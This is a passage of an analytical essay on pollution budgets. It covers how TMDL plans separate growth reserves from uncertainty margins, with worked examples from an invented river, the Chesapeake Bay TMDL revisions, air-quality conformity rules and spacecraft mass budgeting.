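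The slides illustrate this part of a plan with a list of allocations for Toussaint Creek in Ohio. The Blue Moon Motel may discharge 0.022 kg of phosphorus a day, and the village of Genoa's sewage works may discharge 2.57 kg. The list gives each discharger one number, without separating its current discharge from its room to grow.

The unused part of an allocation could be large. If a town built a sewage works for twice its present population, the plant would use only about half of its allocation until the town grew.

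EPA's reviewers accept such spare capacity as a way to allow for growth. The review criteria in EPA's *L. Mississippi River WMO Lakes Final TMDL Decision Document*, for lakes in Minnesota, cover future growth trends if the state considered them. They give the example that a TMDL "could include the design capacity of a wastewater treatment facility". The decision document for Lake Margaret, also in Minnesota, has the same wording.

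A planner can also describe the same choice as a cautious assumption, and so as an implicit margin, because a model with every plant running at full flow predicts more pollution than the river receives today. Either description can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to use both for the same capacity. Clear examples from approved plans are hard to find, partly because the two claims would normally appear in different chapters, so the invented river serves as the example here.

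Suppose the treatment plants on the river have allocations of 20 kg a day, based on design flow, but discharge only 12 kg. All other sources have allocations totaling 80 kg and use them fully, so the allocations add up to the whole estimated capacity of 100 kg. In the chapter on uncertainty, the planner explains that the model assumes full flow at the plants, which leaves an implicit margin of 8 kg. In the chapter on growth, the planner counts the same 8 kg as the plants' spare capacity and says the plan needs no other reserve.

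The plan appears to hold back 16 kg, but there are only 8. As the towns grow, the two claims shrink together:

| Plants' discharge | Total load | Capacity left at the plants | Chance that the load exceeds true capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 92 kg | 8 kg | 15% |
| 16 kg | 96 kg | 4 kg | 30% |
| 20 kg | 100 kg | 0 kg | 50% |

Every plant stays within its permit, so no official has to approve any of these steps. The state would have to limit the allocations to 90 kg to keep the chance of exceeding capacity at 10 percent after the towns have grown. If the plants kept their 20 kg, the other sources would have to cut from 80 kg to 70 kg. Because of the double count, farms and city drains avoid that cut, and swimmers and fish face the extra risk.

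A defender of the implicit margin could reply that plants rarely discharge everything their permits allow. This is partly right. A plant's load depends on its flow and on the concentration of phosphorus in its wastewater, and a careful operator treats the water somewhat better than required to avoid violations. Suppose that the plants run at three-quarters of design flow and at 80 percent of the permitted concentration. They then discharge

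20 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 12 kg

If the operators keep treating the water as well as before, the discharge rises to 16 kg when the flow reaches its full volume. Growth then uses only 4 of the 8 spare kilograms, and the other 4 may continue to protect the river. That protection is not guaranteed, because the permit still allows 20 kg and a plant with an ageing treatment system may need all of it. A state that wanted to rely on those 4 kg should lower the allocation to 16 kg and record the remaining 4 kg as an explicit margin.

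The Conservation Law Foundation (2015) objected that the draft TMDL for phosphorus in Lake Champlain would let wastewater treatment facilities discharge more than they already did. A plan can lower the amount that facilities are permitted to discharge and still let their actual discharges grow, so people who compare permits may disagree with people who compare measured loads about whether the plan requires a cut. The foundation also thought the allocation for developed land was too small to account for the increase in phosphorus from that land.

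### How common merged amounts are

No one appears to have counted how many TMDLs use one amount for both growth and uncertainty. The closest evidence is a review, *Margin of Safety in TMDLs* (2020), for which Robert Nunoo and colleagues sampled plans approved between 2002 and 2016 from EPA's national database. They extracted the margins and the reasons for them with the help of natural language processing, software that analyses written text.

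The most common margin was 10 percent of the estimated loading capacity. Of the explicit margins, 84 percent were set without any method of estimating uncertainty. In his dissertation on the same review, *Utility of Watershed Models*, Nunoo (2020) reports that these plans used conventional values and that few gave reasons. Only 16 percent of the sample calculated the margin in some way.

The margins were generally larger for lakes and for waters that states had designated for the protection of aquatic life. Nunoo also found that margins varied with the state, the EPA region, the model and the amount of data available. The link with data is consistent with planners responding, at least roughly, to uncertainty. The link with state and region could reflect either real differences between rivers or local habit.

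Calculating a margin lets a planner estimate the chance of violating the standard, which setting it at 10 percent of capacity by convention does not. For his own proposal, Nunoo applied a statistical method to a model of Ferson Creek, in the Fox River watershed. He estimated that a margin of 0.04 milligrams per litre could leave a 10 percent chance of violating the standard if the model predicted too little pollution.

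The review grouped margins by place, type of water and method. These groupings do not separate margins that cover only uncertainty from those that also contain growth, so the 84 percent does not measure how often the two are merged. It does help explain why merging is hard to detect. Readers can check whether a calculated margin included a population forecast, but they have no calculation to check when a state chose 10 percent because other states do.

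The number and variety of plans make a direct count difficult too. Quinn, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Tool for Searching USEPA's TMDL Reports Repository to Analyze TMDL Modeling State*, found that states had submitted 71,397 TMDL documents to EPA by 2018 and that the reports rarely followed a defined format. Their tool searches the reports for terms such as the names of models and pollutants, but the version they described did not measure the size of margins. Finding "margin of safety" and "future growth" in the same report also would not show whether they referred to the same load.

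A common outline for TMDL reports would help readers quickly find missing or combined figures. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's template, for example, has separate headings for the margin of safety and reserve capacity, followed by a later chapter on future growth. Double-counted plant capacity would be harder to catch, because a planner could list the same capacity as a cautious assumption under one heading and as spare capacity under the other. To find it, someone would have to compare each plant's allocation with its actual discharge and check how the planner counted the difference.

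## How an amount held for one purpose is spent on the other

A company that wants to open a mine or factory on a polluted river needs a share of the allowed pollution load that nobody else holds. A mistake about what a held-back amount is for can therefore first affect the water when regulators decide on the permit.

### What a new discharger has to show

The federal permit rule in 40 CFR 122.4(i) forbids a permit for a new source whose discharge would cause or contribute to a violation of water-quality standards. If a river already misses its standards and the state has allocated its pollutant load, the applicant must also show that enough of the load allocations remains to cover the new discharge and that existing dischargers are on compliance schedules designed to bring the river up to standard. The permitting authority, usually the state, decides whether the applicant has shown both.

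In the invented river, a factory that asks for 6 kg of phosphorus a day can cite the 10 kg growth reserve, which would fall to 4 kg. It should not be able to cite the 10 kg uncertainty margin, because the rule refers to remaining *allocations* and a margin is load that the state has decided not to allocate. The rule does not explicitly exclude the margin.

The compliance schedules matter because the river has no room for the growth reserve until the existing sources make their cuts. If those sources still discharge 120 kg when the factory opens, the river receives 126 kg against a capacity of 100 kg.

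A federal appeals court enforced this condition in *Friends of Pinto Creek v. EPA* (2007). Carlota Copper Company planned a mine in Arizona that would discharge copper into a creek already polluted with it. EPA granted a permit, relying partly on the company's promise to offset the discharge by cleaning up an old mine upstream. EPA also argued that its TMDL for the creek left enough load for the new mine. The court set the permit aside despite the offset and the unused load, because EPA had not shown that existing dischargers were on schedules that would bring the creek up to standard. The case did not settle whether an applicant may count a margin of safety as remaining load.

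### Few open cases in either direction

Wisconsin's rule lets the state give reserve capacity to sources that a plan left out, so a reserve held for growth can be used to correct mistakes. It is hard to find published examples that give the size of the reserve both before and after the state assigned part of it to an overlooked or miscounted discharger. The 10-pound draw described earlier for reach 108 therefore only illustrates what the rule permits, and it is unclear how often Wisconsin has made such draws.

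Revisions that openly move load from a margin of safety to new dischargers are also hard to find. They would generally need EPA's approval, which may deter states. But a state can use up an implicit margin without lowering any number labelled as a margin, so the lack of open cases is weak evidence that implicit margins are left intact.

The Chesapeake Bay plan has an implicit margin for nitrogen and phosphorus. Its managers later looked for extra load to allocate, and they left an unusually full record of the search.

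### What the Chesapeake Bay plan held back

The Bay's watershed covers 166,000 square kilometres in six states and the District of Columbia. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae in the Bay and leave its deep water short of oxygen. Sediment blocks the light that underwater grasses need.

Early budgets for Chesapeake Bay left out large sources. According to Linker, Batiuk and colleagues (2013), in *Development of the Chesapeake Bay Watershed Total Maximum Daily Load Allocation*, the partners set a goal in 1987 of cutting nutrients by at least 40 percent. When they divided up the cut in 1992, they applied it only to "controllable" loads, which effectively excluded nitrogen from the air, runoff from forests and everything from Delaware, New York and West Virginia. The cut came to 22 percent of all the nitrogen and 33 percent of all the phosphorus that entered the Bay in 1985. A 2003 budget added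 the three missing states, and EPA's TMDL followed in December 2010.

In the *Chesapeake Bay TMDL*, EPA dealt with growth mainly through offsets. A new discharger with no allocation has to find reductions elsewhere that compensate for its entire load. A state can also set aside part of its share for growth and require offsets once that part runs out, which EPA called a "Reserve-Offset Hybrid". This order is sound because once the reserve is empty, new dischargers have to find offsets instead of using the uncertainty margin.

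For sediment, EPA set an explicit margin of 19 percent. Its model predicted that the Bay would widely meet its standards for clear water and underwater grasses at about 8 billion pounds of sediment a year, roughly the load in 2009. Aerial surveys and water samples showed that most of the Bay was missing those standards at that load. EPA therefore allocated only about 6.5 billion pounds:

(8 − 6.5) / 8 ≈ 19%

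Part of this margin corrects an error that EPA already knew about. Less of it is left for errors that nobody has found.

EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* has only an implicit margin for nitrogen and phosphorus. EPA chose a total that would let the deep waters of the central Bay and lower Potomac meet their oxygen standards. Many other parts of the Bay could have met theirs with about 50 million pounds less nitrogen reduction. EPA also assumed that seawater entering the Bay would carry more nutrients than it probably will, because coastal pollution controls should make that water cleaner.

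These assumptions protect different places. A total load chosen for the deep central waters gives extra protection to the rest of the Bay, but not to the deep waters. The assumption about seawater does give the deep waters extra protection, but EPA did not quantify it, so anyone who later wanted to add load could not look up how much there was.

### More load for New York and West Virginia

EPA had to increase the allowed load before the plan was finished. It proposed to divide 190 million pounds of nitrogen and 12.7 million pounds of phosphorus a year among the seven jurisdictions. After New York and West Virginia rejected its method, EPA ran its model again and found that the Bay could take slightly more and still meet its standards. It then gave New York an additional 1 million pounds of nitrogen and 100,000 pounds of phosphorus, and gave West Virginia an additional 200,000 pounds of phosphorus.

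The two states lie upstream, contribute little of the Bay's pollution, and benefit less from a clean Bay than the states on its shores. New York also objected that EPA had based the allocations of sewage works on design flow, which reserved load for future expansion. New York was growing slowly and argued that this favoured faster-growing states. The notes to the final allocations in EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010) describe New York's increase as a response to concerns about equity.

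The increase therefore partly compensated New York for growth reserves that were more useful to other states. It may also have used some of the implicit margin, but nobody can check this without a figure for that margin.

### The temporary reserve that held nothing back

EPA also announced a "temporary reserve" of 5 percent in 2010, which is easy to mistake for either a growth reserve or an uncertainty margin. In a letter to Maryland's environment secretary that July, EPA (2010) put it at 9.37 million pounds of nitrogen and 0.63 million pounds of phosphorus across the watershed. EPA was about to update the two parts of its model that dealt with nutrient management and suburban land, and the updates might show that the states' draft allocations were too high.

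EPA gave two reasons for choosing 5 percent. Rough early runs suggested that the updates would change the allocations by no more than that. EPA also said the previous change of model had lowered the nitrogen total by approximately 5 percent, from about 200 million to about 187 million pounds. On those rounded figures the drop was 6.5 percent, so a 5 percent reserve would not quite have covered another drop of that size.

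EPA asked the states to describe extra pollution controls that they would carry out if their allocations fell, not to leave any load unassigned. Jon Capacasa, who directed EPA's regional water division, explained this that November in a memorandum, *Clarification on Watershed Implementation Plans and 2-Year Milestones* (2010). He called the reserve a planning tool and "not a margin of safety". The final allocations would not be 5 percent lower because of it.

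EPA did set up a 5 percent reserve for model changes, as reported, but the reserve was a list of further cuts and contained no load that a new factory could have used. In July, EPA wanted these extra controls only in case model updates lowered the allocations. By November, Capacasa wrote that EPA would also check whether states had enough extra controls in case their main ones fell short. If both happened, a state might have needed the same controls twice.

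### A promise made before the room was found

The partners returned to the question of extra load in 2017, when they reviewed the plan with a new model. The Principals' Staff Committee, which represents the seven jurisdictions and EPA, was responsible for the decisions. That December, it considered a proposal to set the Bay's capacity at 195 million pounds of nitrogen and 13.7 million pounds of phosphorus a year. In the model, every part of the Bay met its oxygen standards at that level except one stretch of deep channel in Maryland (Chesapeake Bay Program, 2018). That stretch would need a *restoration variance*, a formal allowance to miss the standard by a stated amount, in this case 6 percent.

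New York and West Virginia again wanted larger allocations. The committee committed to repeating the adjustments made for them in 2010, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *CBP Modeling Workgroup Response to PSC Requests for Further Analyses* (2018). New York was to receive another 1 million pounds of nitrogen and 100,000 pounds of phosphorus, and West Virginia another 2 million pounds of nitrogen.

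Only then did the modellers look for the room. Linker, Shenk and Tian (2018), in *Assessment of Chesapeake Assimilation Capacity Application to Phase III Draft Targets*, record that the committee had approved setting the capacity "at a higher level, as needed", provided that the Bay still met its standards with the 6 percent variance. They tested four versions of the promised increase, adding New York's share to the Susquehanna River and West Virginia's to the Potomac. The table gives the amount by which the deep channel would miss its standard:

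| Part of the promised load added | Deep channel misses its standard by |
|---|---|
| None | 5.87% |
| One quarter | 6.17% |
| Half | 6.47% |
| Three quarters | 6.69% |
| All | 6.95% |

Linker and colleagues concluded that the Bay could take half, which meant 500,000 pounds more nitrogen and 50,000 pounds more phosphorus from the Susquehanna, and 1 million pounds more nitrogen from the Potomac.

Half the promised load gives 6.47 percent, above the limit of 6. Rounding is the likely explanation, because EPA had reported such results in whole percentages since 2010. The result for half the load rounds down to 6 percent, while the result for three quarters rounds up to 7.

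Rounding would account for nearly four-fifths of the new room if the result rises in a straight line between the first two rows. On that assumption, the result reaches exactly 6 percent when about 11 percent of the promised load, or about 325,000 pounds of nitrogen, has been added. The modellers found room for 1.5 million pounds.

A model of an estuary this size cannot reliably distinguish 6.0 percent from 6.4. The modellers could reasonably argue that refusing load over a few tenths of a point would treat the results as more exact than they are, but the same imprecision is a reason to keep a margin. The model could be wrong in either direction, yet the rounding was used here only to add load.

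The same runs also showed worse results in two small rivers. With half the promised load, the deep water of the Magothy River missed its standard by 5.40 percent, up from 1.21 percent, and that of the South River by 7.64 percent, up from 2.96 percent. The modellers' conclusion refers only to the deep channel. They may have discounted the Magothy result because EPA had found in 2010 that its earlier model could not reliably simulate that river.

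### Who received the new room

The two states that had been promised load received all of it. Batiuk (2018), in *Adjustments to the Bay's Assimilative Capacity*, a presentation to the committee that March, assigned the Susquehanna amount to New York and the Potomac amount to West Virginia, with zero in a third column headed "Reserve". Batiuk, who was EPA's associate director for science at the Bay office, asked the committee to raise the official capacity to 196.5 million pounds of nitrogen and 13.75 million pounds of phosphorus.

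The extra load meant that existing sources in the two states had to cut less, not that new dischargers had used up a margin. The partners themselves forecast that changes in population and land use would lower New York's nitrogen load by 0.74 million pounds by 2025. West Virginia agreed to take 1.5 million pounds instead of its original 2 million, which would have meant that the state had already met its nitrogen goal in 2013.

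West Virginia also asked the partnership to commit to allowing it enough extra nitrogen to avoid any further effort if its loads turned out higher than estimated. This could happen if, for example, pollution controls worked less well than the model assumed. The state wanted the same commitment if the partners demanded more cuts because of climate change. Unless the Bay could absorb more nitrogen than estimated, other states would then have to cut more or the Bay would lose protection. An uncertainty margin is meant to protect the water, but this commitment would protect one state from having to make further cuts because of an error.

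The record shows that the committee promised the load before anyone had found room for it, and that all the room went to two states. The claim that those states received part of the uncertainty margin is an inference. A better model can reveal real capacity that the old one missed, and a state may fairly use it. But the modellers stopped at the largest tested load that still rounded down to the limit, and they did not show that the deep channel was as well protected as before.

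### Credit for cleaner air that had not arrived

The new capacity covered only half of the promise to New York, so the modellers looked for the rest in the 2010 plan's allowance for nitrogen from car exhausts and power stations that falls directly onto the Bay. The plan allowed 15.7 million pounds a year. Federal air rules were expected to reduce the amount to 15.6 million pounds in 2025 and 14.9 million in 2030, 0.8 million below the allowance.

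A pound of nitrogen harms the deep channel more or less depending on where it enters the Bay, so the modellers used exchange rates. In their units, a million pounds of nitrogen has an effect of 15.83 if it falls on the Bay, 16.33 if it arrives by the Susquehanna and 14.05 if it arrives by the upper Potomac. A million pounds of phosphorus from the Susquehanna has an effect of 38.50. The cleaner air was therefore worth

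0.8 × 15.83 ≈ 12.66

and the second half of New York's promise, 500,000 pounds of nitrogen and 50,000 pounds of phosphorus, used up

(0.5 × 16.33) + (0.05 × 38.50) ≈ 10.09

The remaining 2.57 units, divided by the Potomac's 14.05, came to about 180,000 pounds of nitrogen for West Virginia.

The arithmetic works, but most of the reduction would come after 2025, the year by which the states were supposed to have all their own controls in place. Linker and colleagues asked whether the partners could give out load based on reductions that had not yet happened. They argued that the partners could, because the air rules were already in force and only their effects were delayed. The partners already gave farmers credit for measures whose benefits might take decades to reach the Bay.

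The Chesapeake Bay Program summary described the arrangement as "effectively borrowing from the future". The forecast included cuts from the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule on power stations that EPA was then reviewing. It left out the cuts states would need to meet a newer ozone standard, which the modellers expected to be larger, so it may have been cautious overall. Even so, if New York and West Virginia used their full shares in 2025, the Bay would receive the extra load several years before the cleaner air made up for it.

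Less nitrogen would also fall on the land around the Bay. Batiuk credited 320,000 pounds of this reduction to West Virginia, to complete the state's 1.5 million, and put the remaining 390,000 pounds in the "Reserve" column. The committee could hold that amount until it settled the final targets, or return it to the states as credit after 2025. Neither option set it aside for new dischargers or for errors, so this reserve was a surplus that had no assigned purpose yet.

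The committee unanimously approved the final targets on July 9, 2018, allowing New York 11.53 million pounds of nitrogen a year and West Virginia 8.22 million, out of a total of 201.41 million. That total is higher than the 196.5 million pounds that Batiuk had proposed as the Bay's capacity, but this does not prove that the partners gave out too much. By Batiuk's rule of thumb, removing 7 pounds from the James River, near the mouth of the Bay, does as much good as removing 1 pound from the Susquehanna. Two totals with different mixes of rivers can therefore have the same effect on the deep channel, but readers cannot tell from the totals alone whether these two do.

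### The full reservoir behind Conowingo Dam

While the partners were looking for 1.5 million pounds of room, they also had to deal with a much larger unplanned load. For decades, the reservoir behind Conowingo Dam, on the lower Susquehanna, trapped sediment and nutrients that would otherwise have reached the Bay, but it has now filled with sediment. The partners estimated that they would have to remove another 6 million pounds of nitrogen and 0.26 million pounds of phosphorus a year to make up for the lost trapping.

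No new discharger caused this load, so it should count against the uncertainty margin until the partners find cuts, like the load from the septic tanks in the invented river. But the nutrient margin had no stated size, so nobody could tell whether it was large enough.

The partners considered dividing the extra cuts among the states. If only the states along the Susquehanna had made them, Pennsylvania would have had to cut its nitrogen by a further 7.3 percent and New York by 5.4 percent. Spreading the cuts across the whole watershed would have lowered those figures to 4.5 and 3.0 percent, but Delaware would have had to cut 6.9 percent. The partners' water-quality team recommended a separate plan for the dam instead. Because all the jurisdictions had benefited from the reservoir, they would pool money and other resources and pay for cuts where cutting was cheapest. The team also wanted to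 settle the role of Exelon, the energy company involved with the dam.

A separate plan makes sense as a way to share costs, and it kept the error out of any state's growth reserve. But the extra room for New York and West Virginia depended on that plan delivering its cuts. The modellers got their starting point of 5.87 percent by assuming that the reservoir's additional load was not reaching the Bay. In an earlier run that included the full reservoir, the deep channel missed its standard by 8.0 percent, which left no room for either state without those cuts.

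Climate change raised a similar problem. The partners estimated that it would add about 9 million pounds of nitrogen a year by 2025, six times the 1.5 million pounds of extra room found for the two states. The water-quality team recommended publishing the estimate and asking each state to describe its strategy, but wanted better science before requiring the cuts. States could include the load in their plans earlier if they chose. Waiting was defensible because the estimate was uncertain, but it is harder to defend when the partners were also giving out extra room based on a rounded model result.

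The partners treated ordinary growth more strictly. They expected the watershed to gain 2 million people between 2010 and 2025, and they expected new homes and changes in land use to add 4 million pounds of nitrogen. States had to write their plans for the conditions expected in 2025, so they had to offset the increase with cuts instead of taking it out of a margin.

The partners later wrote a separate plan for Conowingo, but the watershed did not reach its nitrogen goal by 2025. In December 2025, the partners adopted a revised Bay agreement that extends the work to 2040. In 2013, the watershed sent about 249 million pounds of nitrogen to the Bay, far more than either estimate of the Bay's capacity, 195 or 196.5 million. While loads remain well above both estimates, measurements in the Bay cannot show which was closer, so the delay also postpones any real test of the 2018 decision.

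### A safety margin that road traffic can use

American air-quality rules explicitly allow a state to give away an amount called a safety margin. A region that has cleaned up its air enough to meet a national standard must write a *maintenance plan* showing that it will keep meeting the standard. The plan includes a budget for emissions from road vehicles. Before planners approve new roads, they must show that traffic emissions will stay within this budget, a requirement called *transportation conformity*.

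The conformity rule, in 40 CFR 93.101, defines the safety margin as the amount by which projected emissions from all sources fall below the total that would satisfy the air-quality requirement. Unlike an uncertainty margin, it can be calculated without estimating how wrong the projections might be, so a region could have a large safety margin even if its projections were very uncertain. Until the state decides what to do with the safety margin, it is closer to the surplus described earlier, which has no stated purpose.

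Suppose that a region can emit 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a day and still meet the standard. Its plan projects 170 tons in the final year, of which road vehicles emit 60. The safety margin is

200 − 170 = 30 tons

The state assigns 9 of the 30 tons to road traffic, which raises the vehicle budget from 60 to 69 tons. The other 21 tons remain unassigned. If vehicles use their whole budget and all other projections are right, the region will emit 179 tons.

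Those 9 tons can serve as both a growth reserve and an uncertainty margin. People may drive more than the planners expected, which is growth. A revision of the official vehicle emissions model may also raise the estimate for the same cars, which corrects an error. Indiana, for example, has justified such additions as room for variation in both travel models and traffic forecasts.

Tons used for one purpose are unavailable for the other. Suppose that a new model raises the estimate for the original traffic from 60 to 66 tons. Planners can still approve their roads, but the correction uses 6 of the 9 tons and leaves only 3 for more driving. If extra traffic had already used all 9 tons, the correction would have put vehicles over their budget, at 75 tons or more. The state would then have to revise the plan or the planners would have to change their projects, even though the region as a whole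 might still be well below 200 tons.

The rule guards well against hidden draws on the safety margin. Under 40 CFR 93.124, transport planners may not assume they can use the margin just because it exists. The air-quality plan must state how much higher vehicle emissions could be and expressly make that amount available to the planners. In the example, the public can see the 9 tons in the draft plan and object to them.

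A state can comply with the safeguard by assigning 9 tons to traffic without explaining how much is for extra driving and how much is for errors in the model. A more informative plan would assign, say, 3 tons to growth and 6 to model changes, and require a public revision before planners used the 6 tons for new roads.

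## Whether to keep two accounts or one

Splitting a held-back amount in two can leave one account short while the other has a surplus. If the region in the traffic example kept 3 tons for extra driving and 6 for model changes, a correction of 7 tons would force it to revise its plan even if drivers had used only 1 of their 3 tons. A single account of 9 tons would have covered both. A regulator therefore needs a good reason to keep growth and uncertainty separate, and in some budgets there may not be one.

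### The argument for separation

The argument starts from three claims about what happens when both amounts sit in one pool:

- A draw for growth is planned, and it lasts for years.
- The need for a margin does not fall when new sources arrive.
- Applicants press for draws, while nobody owns the margin.

If these assumptions are true, each permit permanently removes load from the pool, and nobody has a strong interest in stopping the permits when only the margin is left. A common pool will therefore tend to lose its margin.

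Draws on a growth reserve usually last. A company that is allowed to discharge 6 kg of phosphorus a day designs a factory around that figure and borrows money to build it. The state can lower the limit when the permit comes up for renewal, but that means taking load away from a working business. Spacecraft engineers, who budget mass much as a state budgets phosphorus, see a similar pattern. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues write in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, a paper from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, that a spacecraft's mass rarely goes down during development, and that in many projects with too little margin, the margin erodes before launch.

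One exception is a building site that needs to pump muddy water into the river for a single summer. A pool could lend the site load that is unused that year and take it back in the autumn.

The claim about the margin is true almost by definition, because opening a factory doesn't itself change how uncertain the river's true capacity is. The factory's permit may require it to monitor the water downstream, and the results could justify a smaller margin. But the state could pay for the same monitoring without allowing any new discharges.

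The claim about pressure has the weakest evidence. It fits what happened in the Chesapeake Bay, where two states were promised extra load before anyone had found room for it. But it would be more accurate to say that the margin has weaker defenders than that "nobody owns the margin." EPA has to approve most changes to a margin, and an environmental group sued the agency over the copper mine on Pinto Creek and won. Existing dischargers also have some reason to object to a new factory, because the state may demand further cuts from them if the river turns out to be overloaded. Still, an applicant stands to gain a whole factory, while each swimmer faces only a slightly higher chance of dirty water and may never hear about the permit.

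So the conclusion holds as a tendency, and nobody appears to have measured how strong it is. A state could also prevent the loss by pooling 20 kg and forbidding permits from using the last 10 kg, but the budget would then still have two accounts in practice.

### How much a pool can save

The best case for a pool rests on how independent errors combine. Suppose that future growth and the error in the capacity estimate are independent, that each is normally distributed around zero, and that covering either one with 90 percent confidence takes 10 kg.

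Two accounts hold 20 kg. But growth and error are unlikely to be large at the same time, and if one of them turns out negative it offsets the other. A pool that covers their sum with 90 percent confidence needs only

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 kg

The state could leave the other 5.9 kg with the existing sources, which would have to cut their load from 120 kg to 85.9 kg instead of 80 kg. The smaller cut would be a real benefit to a farm or a small town.

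The pool also appears more reliable. It covers the total 90 percent of the time with less load, whereas two separate accounts that are each large enough 90 percent of the time are both large enough only 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). But this comparison overstates the pool's advantage because it treats two very different failures as equal. The state refuses a permit when a growth reserve runs out, but pollution in the river exceeds the standard when a margin is too small.

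Engineers used this kind of averaging on Cassini, the mission to Saturn. Karpati and colleagues describe an exchange, run rather like a stock market, for trading the payload's contingencies. Parts of the spacecraft that needed more could get it from parts that had too much. The exchange pooled many allowances with the same purpose, which is easier to justify than pooling allowances with different purposes.

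### When the saving disappears

The figure of 14.1 kg depends on growth being centred on zero, which means that the load from sources is as likely to fall as to rise. A state that sets up a growth reserve normally expects some growth. Let the expected growth be g, and keep the growth reserve at 10 kg, still enough for 90 percent confidence. The pool now needs

g + √(10² + (10 − g)²)

The pool must include all of the expected growth, g. Only the uncertain part, 10 − g, combines with the 10 kg held for error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

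| Expected growth | Held for uncertainty about growth | Pool needed | Saving compared with two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 10 kg | 14.1 kg | 5.9 kg |
| 5 kg | 5 kg | 16.2 kg | 3.8 kg |
| 8 kg | 2 kg | 18.2 kg | 1.8 kg |
| 10 kg | 0 kg | 20 kg | 0 kg |

A combined account can safely be smaller than two separate ones only if some of the growth reserve may go unused. On any river where developers are waiting for permits, the whole reserve will probably be used, because the state will keep granting permits until it is gone. If the state had set aside only 14.1 kg for growth and uncertainty together, 10 kg of growth would leave 4.1 kg for uncertainty, and the chance of exceeding the river's capacity would be about 30 percent instead of 10 percent.

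The saving also shrinks if growth and error tend to rise together. A building boom can bring new applicants and push existing sources above their estimated loads at the same time. With a correlation of 0.5, the pool in the first row would have to be 17.3 kg instead of 14.1 kg, and with perfect correlation it would have to be the full 20 kg.

Pooling therefore makes most sense where growth is uncertain, unrelated to the errors and easy to reverse, which is true of few rivers under development pressure.

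### How spacecraft engineers separate growth from margin

A rocket can carry only a certain mass to a given orbit, and spacecraft tend to get heavier between first drawings and launch. The American standard for managing spacecraft mass is *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). NASA engineers who studied mass growth in past programmes recommended that the agency require the standard in its procurements.

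ISO's international standard *Space systems* (2022) builds up the mass budget in layers. It starts with the *basic mass*, the best estimate of the current design's mass. Engineers add a *mass growth allowance* for the design changes they still expect within the agreed scope, which gives the predicted mass. Next comes a contractor's margin for uncertainties during the design, and then a customer reserve. MacKenzie (2016), in a training presentation on satellite mass growth, specifies that the margin covers omissions and refinements of existing requirements, while the customer reserve covers changes outside the original scope.

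In this field, a mass growth allowance corrects an estimate that engineers already expect to be too low, rather than covering new sources. It therefore resembles the climate-driven loss of capacity that a state should subtract before it sets its margin. The customer reserve is the closest match to a river's growth reserve.

An invented spacecraft shows how the layers work. Suppose that its mass limit is 1,400 kg:

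1,400 = 1,000 (basic mass) + 160 (growth allowance) + 160 (margin) + 80 (customer reserve)

If an electronics box estimated at 20 kg turns out to weigh 23 kg, the extra 3 kg comes out of the growth allowance. If the designers forgot 30 kg of cables, that mass comes out of the margin, just as the forgotten septic tanks count against the river's margin. If the customer asks for another camera weighing 50 kg, that mass comes out of the customer reserve.

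The US Air Force adapted the American standard for its own contracts. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018) distinguishes the growth allowance from the errors in measuring and calculating mass, and states that the two "must not be confused". (These errors are not the mass margin either.) A growth allowance is never negative, and engineers add it up item by item. Errors can go in either direction, so engineers may combine them by squares. Four boxes with growth allowances of 3 kg each need 12 kg in total, while four boxes with independent errors of 3 kg each have a combined error of

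√(4 × 3²) = 6 kg

The pooling calculation treated expected and uncertain growth differently for the same reason. Expected increases add up in full, and only errors that can cancel out justify a smaller total.

The Space and Missile Systems Center also grades a project's growth allowance and margin at each stage of the design. These are the thresholds for green, the best of three grades, as percentages of basic mass:

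| Milestone | Growth allowance | Margin | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to proceed | over 15% | over 15% | over 30% |
| Preliminary design review | over 12% | over 9% | over 21% |
| Critical design review | over 7% | over 5% | over 12% |
| Released design | over 3% | over 2% | over 5% |
| Final | 0% | over 1% | over 1% |

The last column shows how a combined figure can mislead. A mostly new design with a growth allowance of 25 percent and a margin of 6 percent at authority to proceed has a total of 31 percent, which is graded green even though the margin alone is graded red, the worst grade. A manager with the full table would see this, but one who saw only the total would think the project had plenty of room.

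Both amounts shrink as the launch approaches because engineers learn more about the spacecraft and can eventually weigh it. The margin also depends on what they know at the start. If parts reused without changes make up more than half of the mass, the recommended margin at authority to proceed is over 8 percent instead of over 15. A state cannot measure a river's capacity directly, as engineers can weigh a spacecraft, so it cannot reduce its margin on a timetable in the same way.

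Even spacecraft engineers do not always keep two accounts. When a mission is at an early stage, the Goddard design laboratory typically adds a 30 percent mass margin on top of the growth allowances. For electrical power, it applies a single contingency of at least 30 percent and no further margin. Karpati and colleagues explain that this avoids an unrealistic buildup of contingency. A single account is easier to defend here than in a river's pollution budget, because the laboratory produces an early concept that the customer will probably change, and no outside applicant is waiting for a share of the power.

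### Whether two published figures cause trouble

One objection to a regulator publishing separate accounts is that two figures suggest false precision. Nobody can say whether the invented river needs 9 kg of margin or 11, so a plan that lists 10 kg for uncertainty and 10 kg for growth may look more exact than it is. But a combined figure of 20 kg is the sum of the same two guesses, and readers can't tell from it which guess is weaker. The state can address this by rounding, giving a range and saying where a figure is only customary. Broad grades such as the Air Force's would also help.

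Publishing an idle 10 kg probably also invites developers to ask for it. One response is to hide the margin in cautious assumptions. Spacecraft engineers have long experience with hidden margins, which can be expensive. A published Goddard rule requires thermal engineers to leave 5°C between a component's predicted worst-case temperature and its limit. The predictions usually already assume the harshest environment, the worst state of the coatings and the most extreme power use all at once.

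Karpati and colleagues report a comparison of these predictions with data from 209 temperature sensors on seven missions. On average, the readings were 16°C below the worst-case hot predictions. In a separate study of four radiator designs, the published 5°C rule alone added 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator per 100 watts of heat. Karpati and colleagues conclude that engineers could probably use smaller margins without adding much risk.

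Hidden caution also accumulates when one team passes its figures to the next. In the paper's example, radio engineers add 30 percent to a data rate and choose larger equipment to handle it. Power engineers then add 30 percent to the equipment's electricity use. Thermal engineers size a radiator for the larger power system and add their own temperature margin. By the end, it is hard to tell how many layers of contingency the design contains.

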